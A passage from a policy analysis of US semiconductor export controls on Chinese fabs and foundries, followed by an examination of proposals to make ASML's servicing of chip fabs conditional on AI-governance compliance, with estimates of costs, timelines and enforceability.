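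The DRAM threshold has moved twice. In 2022 BIS set it at a half-pitch of 18 nm, where half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines. In December 2024 it replaced this with a limit on cell size, using the size that the roadmap gives for an 18 nm half-pitch. A standard DRAM cell occupies six squares with sides of one half-pitch, so its area is 6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm². But the cells in real "18 nm" products were larger than the roadmap's, so some fabs that BIS had meant to cover fell outside the rule. Six weeks later BIS raised the limit to 0.0026 µm², which by the same formula is a half-pitch of about 21 nm. BIS (2025) acknowledged that the new limit covered DRAM fabs that the December definition had missed. Any such fab was reclassified as advanced even if its equipment had not changed. The likely target was CXMT, China's main DRAM maker.

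### What suppliers and American engineers may not do

Section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending any item "subject to" the regulations for use in chipmaking at an advanced fab in China. These items are American goods and some foreign goods with American content or technology, including small parts such as a pump seal. The restriction applies to the whole facility, so if one line makes 14 nm chips, a spare part for the 40 nm line beside it needs a licence too.

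Under Section 744.23, support for a fab in China depends on who owns it as well as which chips it makes. The rule covers both Chinese and foreign-owned fabs, but BIS presumes denial of license applications if the fab's owner has its headquarters in China and approval if the headquarters are in the United States or a listed partner country, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake.

BIS has also extended its controls to some foreign-made equipment. According to a BIS table, these controls apply when a party to the deal is at a Chinese fab making advanced logic or DRAM. The table does not list advanced NAND fabs. Exports from the Netherlands and Japan are exempt because both countries run their own controls, but the MATCH Act's fallback would override that exemption.

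Section 744.6 restricts what "US persons" may do, meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States. According to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as of August 2026, they may not ship foreign-made items to an advanced Chinese-owned fab, authorise such a shipment, or maintain or repair such items there without a licence. For example, an American who worked for a Chinese toolmaker could not fix one of its etching machines at such a fab.

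The section exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in partner countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An American engineer at ASML could service a scanner at an advanced Chinese fab without breaking this section, although ASML told its American staff to stop such work in 2022. Dutch licensing and the rules on American parts would still apply. The exemption covers employees of American toolmakers as individuals, but the companies themselves remain bound.

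A US person needs a licence to ship some of the most capable foreign machines, including certain DUV scanners, to any fab in China, but needs a licence to service those machines only at an advanced fab. If two Chinese fabs owned identical scanners, an American freelancer working for a Chinese service company could, without a licence, repair the one that prints 28 nm chips but not the one that prints 14 nm chips.

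According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, BIS clarified that the controls on hardware and software also apply to the software keys and licence keys that unlock them. If a machine at an advanced fab needed a renewed key to keep running, its American maker would need permission to send one. Washington therefore already has a legal basis for refusing to renew any keys that American firms supply.

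### How a supplier learns what a fab makes

The supplier has to find out for itself what a factory makes. The regulations in the eCFR list the evidence it should review: public information, the capability of the equipment, proprietary market data and the customer's own statement about end use. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier does not escape liability by avoiding the question. The supplier can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular fab.

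If the supplier still cannot tell whether a fab is below the threshold, it must apply for a licence anyway for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the US control list. This removes most of the supplier's incentive to avoid finding out. It also shifts the burden of proof to the fab, which has the best information and a reason to share it if it wants parts without a licence.

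ArentFox Schiff notes that BIS issued new guidance on warning signs at the same time. One sign is an order for a machine designed for advanced chips from a fab that claims to make only older ones. Another is a physical connection, such as a bridge that carries wafers, between the customer's building and one that makes advanced chips. The rule applies to individual facilities, so a company could otherwise take deliveries in one building for use in the next.

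Toolmakers probably know more than this list suggests. An engineer who tunes an etching machine to cut through a 200-layer memory stack, or matches scanners for repeated exposures of one layer, will almost certainly know what the fab is making. But a vendor that profits from the sale has little incentive to volunteer this information, and once it withdraws its engineers, it can no longer see what the fab makes. A fab below the threshold can also move above it between visits.

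### The South Korean fabs in China

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. By common industry estimates, Xi'an produces more than a third of Samsung's NAND, and Wuxi a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. All three fabs make chips advanced enough to meet the thresholds, so in October 2022 they faced the same licence requirement as YMTC, whose American suppliers left within days.

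Washington instead gave the South Korean companies a one-year reprieve. In October 2023 it replaced the reprieve with "validated end-user" status, which lets a named foreign site receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The status covered American equipment and parts but not EUV machines. Companies that hold it must disclose their ownership, keep records, certify that they follow the conditions, accept on-site reviews by American officials and use the goods only at the approved sites.

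The exclusion of EUV limited what the fabs could make. Korean newspapers reported in early 2024 that SK Hynix planned to produce a newer generation of DRAM in Wuxi by sending the wafers to South Korea for their EUV layers and bringing them back. When both companies took American subsidies for factories in the United States, they also agreed not to expand the capacity of advanced fabs in China by more than 5% for ten years.

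On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the standing permission on 31 December. TSMC's fab in Nanjing lost the same status. BIS said it intended to grant licences for running the companies' existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. It expected about a thousand more licence applications a year. A fab that needs parts every week would have had difficulty working that way, because a late approval for a single component can idle a machine.

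The licences that replaced validated end-user status were less restrictive than the announcement implied. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported that both companies received annual licences to bring in chipmaking equipment during 2026. In a statement that SoylentNews reposted, TSMC said its own annual licence allowed supplies to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses". Day to day, this resembles the old arrangement. The important difference is that shipments now stop unless officials renew the licence, whereas before they continued until officials acted to stop them.

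The bar on upgrades also seems to have softened. Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), citing an October Reuters report, said that Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory. Samsung confirmed its upgrade and said it was working closely with Washington. Either BIS relaxed the policy it had announced in 2025, or it reads "upgrade" more narrowly than the companies do. The size of the investments is not public.

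### What the companies changed

*Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even as access to Western tools became less predictable. The companies are spending while they can, but uncertainty is probably not their only motive. Analysts quoted in the Reuters report pointed to competition and to demand for memory from AI. Converting a line to more layers also raises its output without more wafers.

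Samsung and SK Hynix have also looked for suppliers that Washington cannot stop. *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (Wang, 2026) cites a report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that the companies began testing etching machines from the Chinese firm AMEC about two years earlier for possible use in their Chinese fabs. That would be about mid-2024, when the standing permission was less than a year old and a year before Washington withdrew it, so the companies evidently did not trust it to last.

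Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were also replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean, American and other ones, in case US controls tightened. This is compatible with the earlier report if the companies want Chinese machines as a fallback inside China and fewer of them elsewhere. Splitting their supply chains this way would add some cost.

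None of the South Korean fabs is known to have stopped for lack of parts, so this case provides little evidence of how much damage a refusal would do. It suggests that companies respond to a condition long before anyone enforces it, and that some of their responses weaken later enforcement, such as approving AMEC etchers that don't depend on American engineers to keep them running.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

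Rules on Chinese fabs would matter less if a Chinese company could order the chips from a foundry abroad. Huawei did this with TSMC, apparently through an intermediary, after TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020 to comply with American restrictions.

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made on its 7 nm process. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. Reuters then reported that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining firm Bitmain, because a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Based on the public evidence, Sophgo presented the design to TSMC as its own, and the US had not blacklisted Sophgo at the time.

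The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials estimated the total at more than two million dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated nearly three million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million and valued the wafers at about $500 million. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so that valuation is consistent with a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

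An Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By that figure, one undetected order gave Huawei the equivalent of at least five years' output from SMIC, which patterns its chips by repeated exposure.

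TSMC knew which process it had used and how large the die was, but not whose product the die would go into. Outsiders noticed only when someone opened a finished processor, and by then most of the dies had presumably left Taiwan. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. The department blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, the same week it rewrote the rules for foundries.

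### The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the same weakness without mentioning TSMC or Huawei. American limits on AI chips depend on performance, which foundries could not reliably verify. Customers could misstate it, contracts could forbid the foundry to analyse a design file, and the file might not be enough to determine it anyway. The existing warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM, missed some chips that were over the limit. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company combine several into a powerful product.

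BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. The 2025 version worked like this:

1. The foundry checks whether it is making logic chips on a 16/14 nm process or smaller, or with non-planar transistors. If not, the rule does not apply.
2. If so, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer claims.
3. The presumption falls away if the designer is "approved", meaning that American officials have vetted it. The initial list had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Qualcomm.
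4. It also falls away if the designer is "authorised". Such a company has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS.
5. For any other designer, the foundry can rebut the presumption by packaging the chip itself outside China and attesting that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies, such as Amkor or ASE, can give the same attestation.
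6. Otherwise the foundry must treat the chip as restricted and obtain any licence that this requires.

For chips without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Foundries also had to report quarterly on their authorised designers, listing the products and quantities sold. They had to fill in a vetting form for each designer, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder was listed as the final destination or whether anyone seemed to be overpaying.

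Nobody counts transistors one by one. BIS multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up all the relevant dies in the package. Using rough published densities for TSMC's processes, the limits translate into these areas:

| Process | Transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 90 million | 330 mm² | 445 mm² |
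| 5 nm | 140 million | 215 mm² | 285 mm² |
| 3 nm | 215 million | 140 mm² | 185 mm² |

The die in the Ascend 910B measures about 665 mm², so it would have around 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Sophgo was neither approved nor eligible for authorised status. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC would have had to presume that the order was for a restricted AI chip.

Counting the transistors on all the dies in a package closes another gap. Two 300 mm² dies on a 7 nm process have 27 billion transistors each, which is under the limit, but 54 billion when packaged together. The total is only as reliable as the company that does the packaging, so BIS accepts it only from foundries and from packagers it has vetted.

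A fixed transistor limit becomes stricter as processes shrink. A large phone processor on a 3 nm process already has close to 30 billion transistors. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek are unaffected because they are on the approved list, but a newcomer with a similar chip could need a licence for a product unrelated to AI training.

### The rule's status in December 2026

Authorised status was meant to be temporary, and after 13 April 2026 a designer would have kept it only for 180 days after applying for approval. Days before then, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. The agency expected the delay to lead to about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A company that applied on 31 December would keep its authorised status until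 the end of June 2027.

The rule became stricter on 19 November, when a wider set of controls took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the change narrows the ways a foundry or packager can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, for those designers, certain advanced chips now need a licence to go anywhere in the world. It gives Israel as an example of a country whose designers cannot be authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

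BIS has thus moved from measuring chips towards vetting customers. This makes a repeat of the Sophgo order harder, but the system now depends more on how well and how quickly officials judge companies. A shell company in Taiwan or a partner country could still try to qualify as authorised by hiding its Chinese owners.

### What a fab's records cannot reveal

BIS prefers measures that someone in the supply chain can verify. A foundry knows its own process, and layers and memory cells are visible under a microscope. The foundry and the packager can work out a transistor count together. They can also check a buyer's name against official lists, but that check is weaker. Sophgo, for example, was on no list when TSMC took its orders.

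Performance is harder to verify than transistor count, so the count serves as a substitute. It flags large chips that are not AI accelerators, and it can miss chips with fewer transistors that devote almost all of them to the arithmetic that AI needs. BIS found that chips below its earlier threshold of 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit.

None of these checks can detect how a buyer later uses a chip. The same processor can train a model for an American company or, from a data centre in a third country, for a Chinese one, and the wafer looks the same in both cases. Some American rules rely on companies' promises to fill this gap. Under a licence policy that the Federal Register (2026) published in January, companies seeking to export certain AI chips must certify that the chips are below set performance limits and that the sale will not delay orders from American customers.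 A foundry could help confirm the chips' performance, but it cannot see its customers' order books.

The November rule puts the check on use at the data centre instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre changes its customers. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks who its customers are, and a refusal to provide them is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

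## Proposals to service only factories that make compliant AI chips

The United States restricts exports of chipmaking equipment to hold back one country. Some people who fear that AI companies will build systems nobody can control want to use the same equipment to slow AI development everywhere, because one Dutch firm, ASML, makes every EUV scanner. Most of them want ASML to sell new machines only on certain terms. A few would attach the terms to servicing, or have ASML stop machines remotely. Refusing a sale takes years to affect a fab's output, while stopping its machines remotely, if ASML has that ability, could take minutes.

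### Who has proposed what

Yglesias (2022) argued in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* that a laboratory adopting slow, safe procedures loses ground to a careless one, and that a country imposing them on its own laboratories may lose ground to China. He saw ASML as a possible way around this problem because all modern fabs used its EUV machines. That premise is weaker now that SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei with DUV scanners.

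A forum post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if*, suggests that the EU could ban exports of EUV scanners and the Zeiss optics inside them. Its author concedes that existing machines would keep running for a while. The author is certain that these machines need some maintenance from ASML, but unsure how much.

Others who worry about AI risk have proposed that the EU use that need by telling ASML to service only compliant foundries, meaning foundries that let only compliant AI companies use their chips. An AI company could not escape the rule by moving to a lenient country, because its chips would still come from a foundry that depends on ASML. The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not define a compliant AI company, specify who would decide which companies comply, or mention the foundry's other customers.

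The campaign group PauseAI wants a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. At a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam in December 2025, it demanded that ASML supply only customers who commit to the moratorium, accept checks by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers. "Supply" could cover spare parts as well as new scanners, but the demand does not mention servicing.

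PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, went further in an interview with the Dutch broadcaster RTL in October 2026. According to Omroep Brabant's *Actiegroep over ontsporende AI*, he wants rules like those for nuclear power. Only companies that followed them could buy ASML's advanced machines, and regulators would track the finished chips as they now track uranium. If chips still reached the wrong hands, ASML could switch off the machines remotely, an ability he calls an international stop button. He treats the off-switches as fact, although the public evidence for them is thin.

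In 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the newspaper *De Volkskrant* that ASML sell its best scanners only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI work is peaceful, safe, sustainable and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, agreed that the worries were justified but replied that only international agreements could put meaningful limits on AI. The two positions overlap, since Barten also co-wrote a 2025 paper recommending an AI safety treaty. A condition on ASML's customers could help enforce such a treaty once it existed.

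*From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, a 2026 opinion piece reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, makes the most drastic proposal, a flat ban on exports of ASML's machines. The piece argues that a treaty is unlikely because every country fears losing the race, so the best hope is one actor that controls a choke point and has its own reason to close it. It says the EU would gain from a freeze even if the United States retaliated, because the EU lags in AI models and data centres. It urges the EU to act soon, because ASML's advantage will shrink as rivals learn to copy its machines.

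| Proposal | What ASML would withhold | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post on an EU ban | New EUV scanners | Every foreign buyer |
| Servicing proposal | Servicing | Foundries whose chips reach non-compliant AI companies |
| PauseAI, December 2025 | "Supply" | Customers outside the moratorium |
| Meindertsma, October 2026 | New scanners, then a remote stop | Companies that break international AI rules |
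| Maheshwari and Barten, 2026 | The most advanced scanners | Organisations that develop AI unsafely or undemocratically |
| Opinion piece, 2026 | All new machines | Every foreign buyer |

A ban on sales would slow AI less than its supporters expect. Formosa Deportiva's piece compares the effect to jogging in place, but the 314 EUV machines already in use would keep printing chips. If the world's stock of AI computing power has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If a ban then froze yearly output at its current level, the stock would still grow by two-thirds in the next year and 40% the year after. Chipmakers could also switch wafers from phones and laptops to AI chips. If AI chips took 20% of wafers, they could in principle take five times as many before the fabs ran out of capacity. AI customers would probably outbid the others, so a sales ban might hurt phone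 buyers before it hurt AI companies.

### What "compliant" could mean

Compliance depends on how people behave under both the servicing proposal and Maheshwari and Barten's. Maheshwari and Barten would judge the organisation that buys the scanner, which is workable if that organisation also builds AI, as Musk's companies do. TSMC does not build AI but sells chips to designers such as Nvidia, whose processors reach an AI laboratory through server makers and cloud companies. TSMC can put terms in its own contracts, but it cannot see how its chips are used three sales later.

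PauseAI tries to solve this by having each buyer pass the terms on. But a promise not to build superintelligence needs a test that an inspector can apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers one. Its draft treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps), require approval for runs above 10²², and ban clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check these limits at data centres, so a fab could break the rules only by shipping chips to the wrong place.

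Fabs have most control over compliance if the rule concerns the chip itself. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless somebody regularly authorises them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design that works roughly like a prepaid meter:

1. The designer spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs.
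2. Each block has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works.
3. To get more, the block generates a random number. A regulator signs a licence containing that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its permanent memory. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip fails.

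Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. But Ansari judges that the design still needs research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for the chips to spread widely. The spread may take less time than that. If AI computing power kept tripling every year and every new chip had the controls, chips with the controls would provide about 90% of all AI computing power after two years.

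A weaker version could come sooner. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, including Meindertsma, think that chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips within a year through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. They rate its resistance to tampering as low. A fab would have no part in a firmware control, because the designer can install or remove it after the chip leaves the factory.

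### What research on halting AI says about fabs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, have studied fabs as a place to intervene. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready the main measures are:

| Measure | Readiness |
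|---|---|
| Watch for construction of new fabs | High |
| Shut down fabs in a way that others can verify | High |
| Restrict equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspect fabs | Medium |
| Check that new chips contain the agreed controls | Low |

A "high" rating means that no technological obstacle remains, and a "low" rating means that no working prototype exists. By these ratings, it is easier to confirm that a fab has stopped, which satellites and electricity use can reveal, than to confirm that it makes only permitted chips. A servicing condition requires the second kind of check, because its purpose is to let compliant fabs keep running.

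Ansari is more optimistic about inspection and calls it deployable today. But the rating he cites is for data centres, where an inspector can count processors in racks. A fab has thousands of wafers in process at any moment, for many customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors at a fab would use cameras, stock audits and staff interviews to confirm that chips have the agreed controls, that capacity matches what the fab has declared, and that nothing is leaving without permission.

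Inspection would be manageable because there are few sites. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities making chips below 14 nm in 2023, so placing 20 resident inspectors at each would take fewer than 500 people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly today, which helps any scheme that relies on knowing where the factories are.

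These researchers mostly treat equipment as something to sell or refuse. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should at a minimum let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to accept later inspection. This is a condition on sales to countries. Barnett and colleagues do not mention servicing. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest, as their penalties for violators include cutting off ASML's tools and denying "upstream support from vendors". They do not say how quickly this would work or what else it would stop.

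Servicing may get little attention because most of these plans assume that the United States and China will agree to shut down or inspect their own fabs. Servicing matters more if a government refuses. Barnett and colleagues say that a pause in making new AI chips might, as a last resort, be unilateral. A country without its own fabs would then need a way to stop fabs elsewhere, and withdrawing ASML's engineers is one of the few peaceful options.

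### How a servicing condition could work

None of the campaigners has published a working procedure. A strong version would have six parts.

1. *Rule.* Any AI chip above a set performance must contain licensing circuits like those described above, and the fab may send it only to registered packaging companies. The rule says nothing about anyone's character or intentions.
2. *Certifier.* An international body certifies each fab separately, so that a violation in one building does not endanger a company's other sites. ASML only checks that a fab's certificate is valid before it sends engineers or parts.
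3. *Inspection.* Resident inspectors compare the fab's masks with its declared products. They also take random chips from the line, withhold the licence and see whether the chips stop. Other staff buy AI processors on the open market and open them, as TechInsights did when it found TSMC's die in a Huawei product.
4. *Grace period.* After a finding, the fab has two months to stop making the chip, account for those it has shipped, and appeal.
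5. *Graduated withdrawal.* Over the next three months ASML stops upgrades, then deliveries of new machines, then spare parts and engineers.
6. *Restoration.* Once inspectors confirm that the fab complies, ASML restores support in the reverse order. It keeps each machine's calibration records throughout, so that its engineers can bring the machine back.

From the start, ASML would also need to supply droplet generators and collectors only in exchange for worn ones. Otherwise a fab that expected to lose service would use the grace period to stockpile, as Chinese chipmakers have done. ASML already takes back and reuses most worn parts, so this would extend an existing practice.

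### The premises behind it

Conditional servicing works only if a fab cannot run for long without ASML. A fab that depends on EUV machines would probably be unable to run within months of a cutoff. A cutoff of DUV servicing would take longer to work and be easier to evade. A condition meant to limit AI chips should therefore concentrate on EUV, but that would not affect SMIC, which has no EUV machines. SMIC's output is still small, but a scheme that slowed only TSMC, Samsung and Intel would raise China's share of new AI chips. A supporter who mainly fears an uncontrolled AI system might accept that, but a European government might not.

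Inspectors must be able to detect violations. If 3% of a fab's wafers carry forbidden chips and inspectors test one chip from each of 100 randomly chosen wafers, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one forbidden chip. For a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month, this sample is one wafer in a thousand. But the sample must cover every product, including those that the fab says are not for AI, because a customer can disguise an order, as Sophgo apparently did at TSMC. Inspectors would therefore see designs that foundries promise to keep secret. Chips that pass inspection at the fab can also become noncompliant later, for instance if somebody steals the regulator's signing key.

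The fab must also be able to prevent the violation, or punishing it would be pointless as well as unfair. A fab can refuse to make a design that lacks licensing circuits, but it can't stop a cloud company in another country from renting processors to a laboratory that ignores a moratorium. This is the strongest reason to prefer a rule about the chip over one about its use. However, the controls do not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined government. Until they do, a fab can certify only who ordered a chip and which packager received it.

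Someone must also have the legal power to order ASML to withdraw and be able to withstand the response from the US government and others, and no inspection scheme can provide either of these.

### Four other wafers for every AI wafer

The scanners that ASML services can print AI chips or other chips, depending on what the fab loads into them. If AI chips take a share *s* of the wafers that pass through a fab's scanners, stopping all the scanners halts (1 − *s*) / *s* other wafers for each AI wafer. That is 19 other wafers if the AI share is 5%, 4 if it is 20%, and one-quarter of a wafer if it is 80%.

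The ratio is worse if only some of the AI chips break the rule. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC made 2.9 million of the dies used in Huawei's processors. A wafer holds about 80 dies of that size, so the order needed at least 36,000 wafers. If one fab making 100,000 wafers a month had printed all of them over a year, the order would have been 3% of its output. Stopping that fab would have halted 32 other wafers for each Huawei wafer, and would not have recovered any dies already shipped.

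By this measure, Musk's Terafab is a better target than TSMC. It would probably make mainly AI chips, so few buyers of other chips would suffer. It also has not been built, so ASML could decline to sell it scanners.

Omroep Brabant quotes Bram Nauta, a chip expert at the University of Twente, who compares pressing the stop button to firing a nuclear weapon and predicts chaos. The article adds that cars and phones need chips too. The warning is fair for phones, laptops and servers, whose main processors are made with EUV machines. It is weaker for cars, which mostly use older kinds of chip made with DUV scanners. A withdrawal limited to EUV machines would leave production of most car chips unaffected, at least at first. Carmakers might still suffer if buyers of advanced chips moved their orders to older lines.

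### How far AI would grow before the cutoff worked

Meindertsma acknowledges that chips already sold would keep running. AI companies would also keep receiving new ones for some time after ASML withdrew. The grace period and staged withdrawal in the procedure above take five months. In the earlier example of 20 EUV scanners, a stock of 30 droplet generators adds two months, and the last ones wear out six weeks later. Wafers that have already passed their EUV steps then take perhaps three months to become finished chips, which brings the total to 11.5 months.

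Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts, made in 2024 and 2025, that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Taking the second as a hundredfold in five years gives the following growth before new chips stopped arriving:

| Scenario | Months until new chips stop | Growth at tenfold in two years | Growth at a hundredfold in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cutoff, two months of spares | 6.5 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
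| Full procedure, two months of spares | 11.5 | 3.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Full procedure, nine months of spares | 18.5 | 5.9 times | 4.1 times |

These figures assume that every fab making AI chips loses support on the same day. If only one fab lost support, the others would keep adding to the total. The table slightly overstates growth because it ignores the gradual fall in output as scanners stop. It understates growth if fabs spend their last months printing as many AI chips as they can.

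The warning period makes the procedure fair, but it gives AI companies five extra months, during which their computing power would grow by half or more. Limiting spare parts matters even more, since a nine-month stock nearly doubles the final total compared with a two-month stock.

AI would keep improving even if no new chips were made. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low end is about as fast as the hardware growth in the faster forecast. In that case, freezing the hardware would remove about half of the growth in what AI companies can do, and less if the higher estimates are right. Progress on algorithms would probably slow too, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but it's unclear by how much.

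### Would a fab believe the threat?

The threat of losing service can deter a fab even if the punishment is not very likely. Suppose a fab sells $20 billion of wafers a year, and a withdrawal of service would halt production for six months and cost it $10 billion in sales. A forbidden order worth $500 million, about the value SemiAnalysis put on the wafers for Huawei's dies, would be worth taking only if the fab thought the chance of punishment was below 5%. A serious inspection regime could probably convince the fab that the chance is higher.

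The same fab would have more reason to defy a rule that ended all its AI business. If AI customers provided a fifth of its sales, complying would cost $4 billion a year, and the fab would defy the rule unless it thought the chance of punishment was above 40%. Its own government might also order it to keep producing. A moratorium like PauseAI's would put foundries in this position, but a rule that only required licensing circuits would let them keep most of their AI business.

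Whoever made the threat would also have to be willing to carry it out after a chipmaker ignored it. By then the forbidden chips would have left the fab, and stopping its scanners would mainly hurt phone makers, hospitals and governments that had done nothing wrong, including those in Europe. A chipmaker that understood this might expect the certifier to find an excuse to delay. Barnett sees a similar risk that leaders might not follow through on enforcement, but answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rule abroad. That is reasonable for a deal between the United States and China, in which both would give something up, but less convincing for the Netherlands or the EU acting alone, since Europe has less AI development to restrain and would suffer from the chip shortage like everyone else.

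The graduated steps make the threat more believable because the early ones cause little disruption. ASML could withhold an upgrade, which would limit a fab's growth without reducing its existing output. Bringing the NXE:3800E to full speed, for example, raised the machine's output by about 13%. Refusing to supply new machines would put more money at stake, since TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in new fabs, according to Formosa Deportiva. Few existing products would disappear, so a government might go through with it. But the more believable penalties would also take longer to reduce the supply of AI chips.

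### Narrower penalties

Withdrawing only enough servicing to cover a fab's AI chip production would probably not stop that production, because the fab decides what its remaining scanners print. If a fifth of its scanners stopped, it would drop its least profitable wafers, and AI chips would probably be among the last to go. The certifier could order the fab to cut AI production first and check its wafer records, but by this stage the fab is already breaking the certifier's rules and might not comply.

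A fine, such as the one TSMC reportedly faced over Huawei's dies, penalizes the company but not its customers. Regulators can also make a foundry refuse orders from a particular chip designer, as American rules already do. Both penalties require authority over the foundry, so they are of little use to a government that controls only the equipment maker.

Chips with licensing circuits would let a regulator penalise one data centre, by withholding its licences, without affecting the fab or its other customers. Unlike a servicing cutoff, this would also work on chips already sold. In one proposal Ansari describes, a processor slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence lapses. The servicing condition would then only need to ensure that fabs included the circuits, a simple demand that most could meet. Ansari thinks many states would reject a remote switch held by a single power. Requiring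 several governments to sign each licence might reassure them, though he classes shared approval schemes as speculative, with no prototype.

High-bandwidth memory is another possible target. AI accelerators use most of it, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. If those three sold it only for compliant chips, a violator would lose its supply, while phone and laptop makers would be unaffected. ASML could press the memory makers to agree, because their newest DRAM lines use EUV scanners. But if one refused, withdrawing ASML's engineers would also stop production of ordinary DRAM on the same machines.

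## Who could impose such a condition, and what it would cost them

Five parties could potentially make servicing conditional: ASML itself, the Dutch government, the EU, the United States, and several supplier countries acting together. The United States has the widest legal powers but, at present, little interest in using them to slow AI. Campaigners for conditional servicing often write as if "Europe" or ASML could simply decide on it, and they assume the Dutch government has wider powers than it does. The Dutch government would also be exposed to American retaliation.

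### ASML on its own

ASML could stop servicing a fab within days by recalling its engineers and holding back parts. Its contracts with chipmakers are not public, but service agreements for industrial machines normally guarantee response times and spare parts for a fixed term, and excuse a supplier whose government forbids delivery. ASML would have no such excuse if it acted on its own. A fab that sells $20 billion of wafers a year would lose nearly $400 million in sales in a week's standstill, though the contracts probably cap what it could claim.

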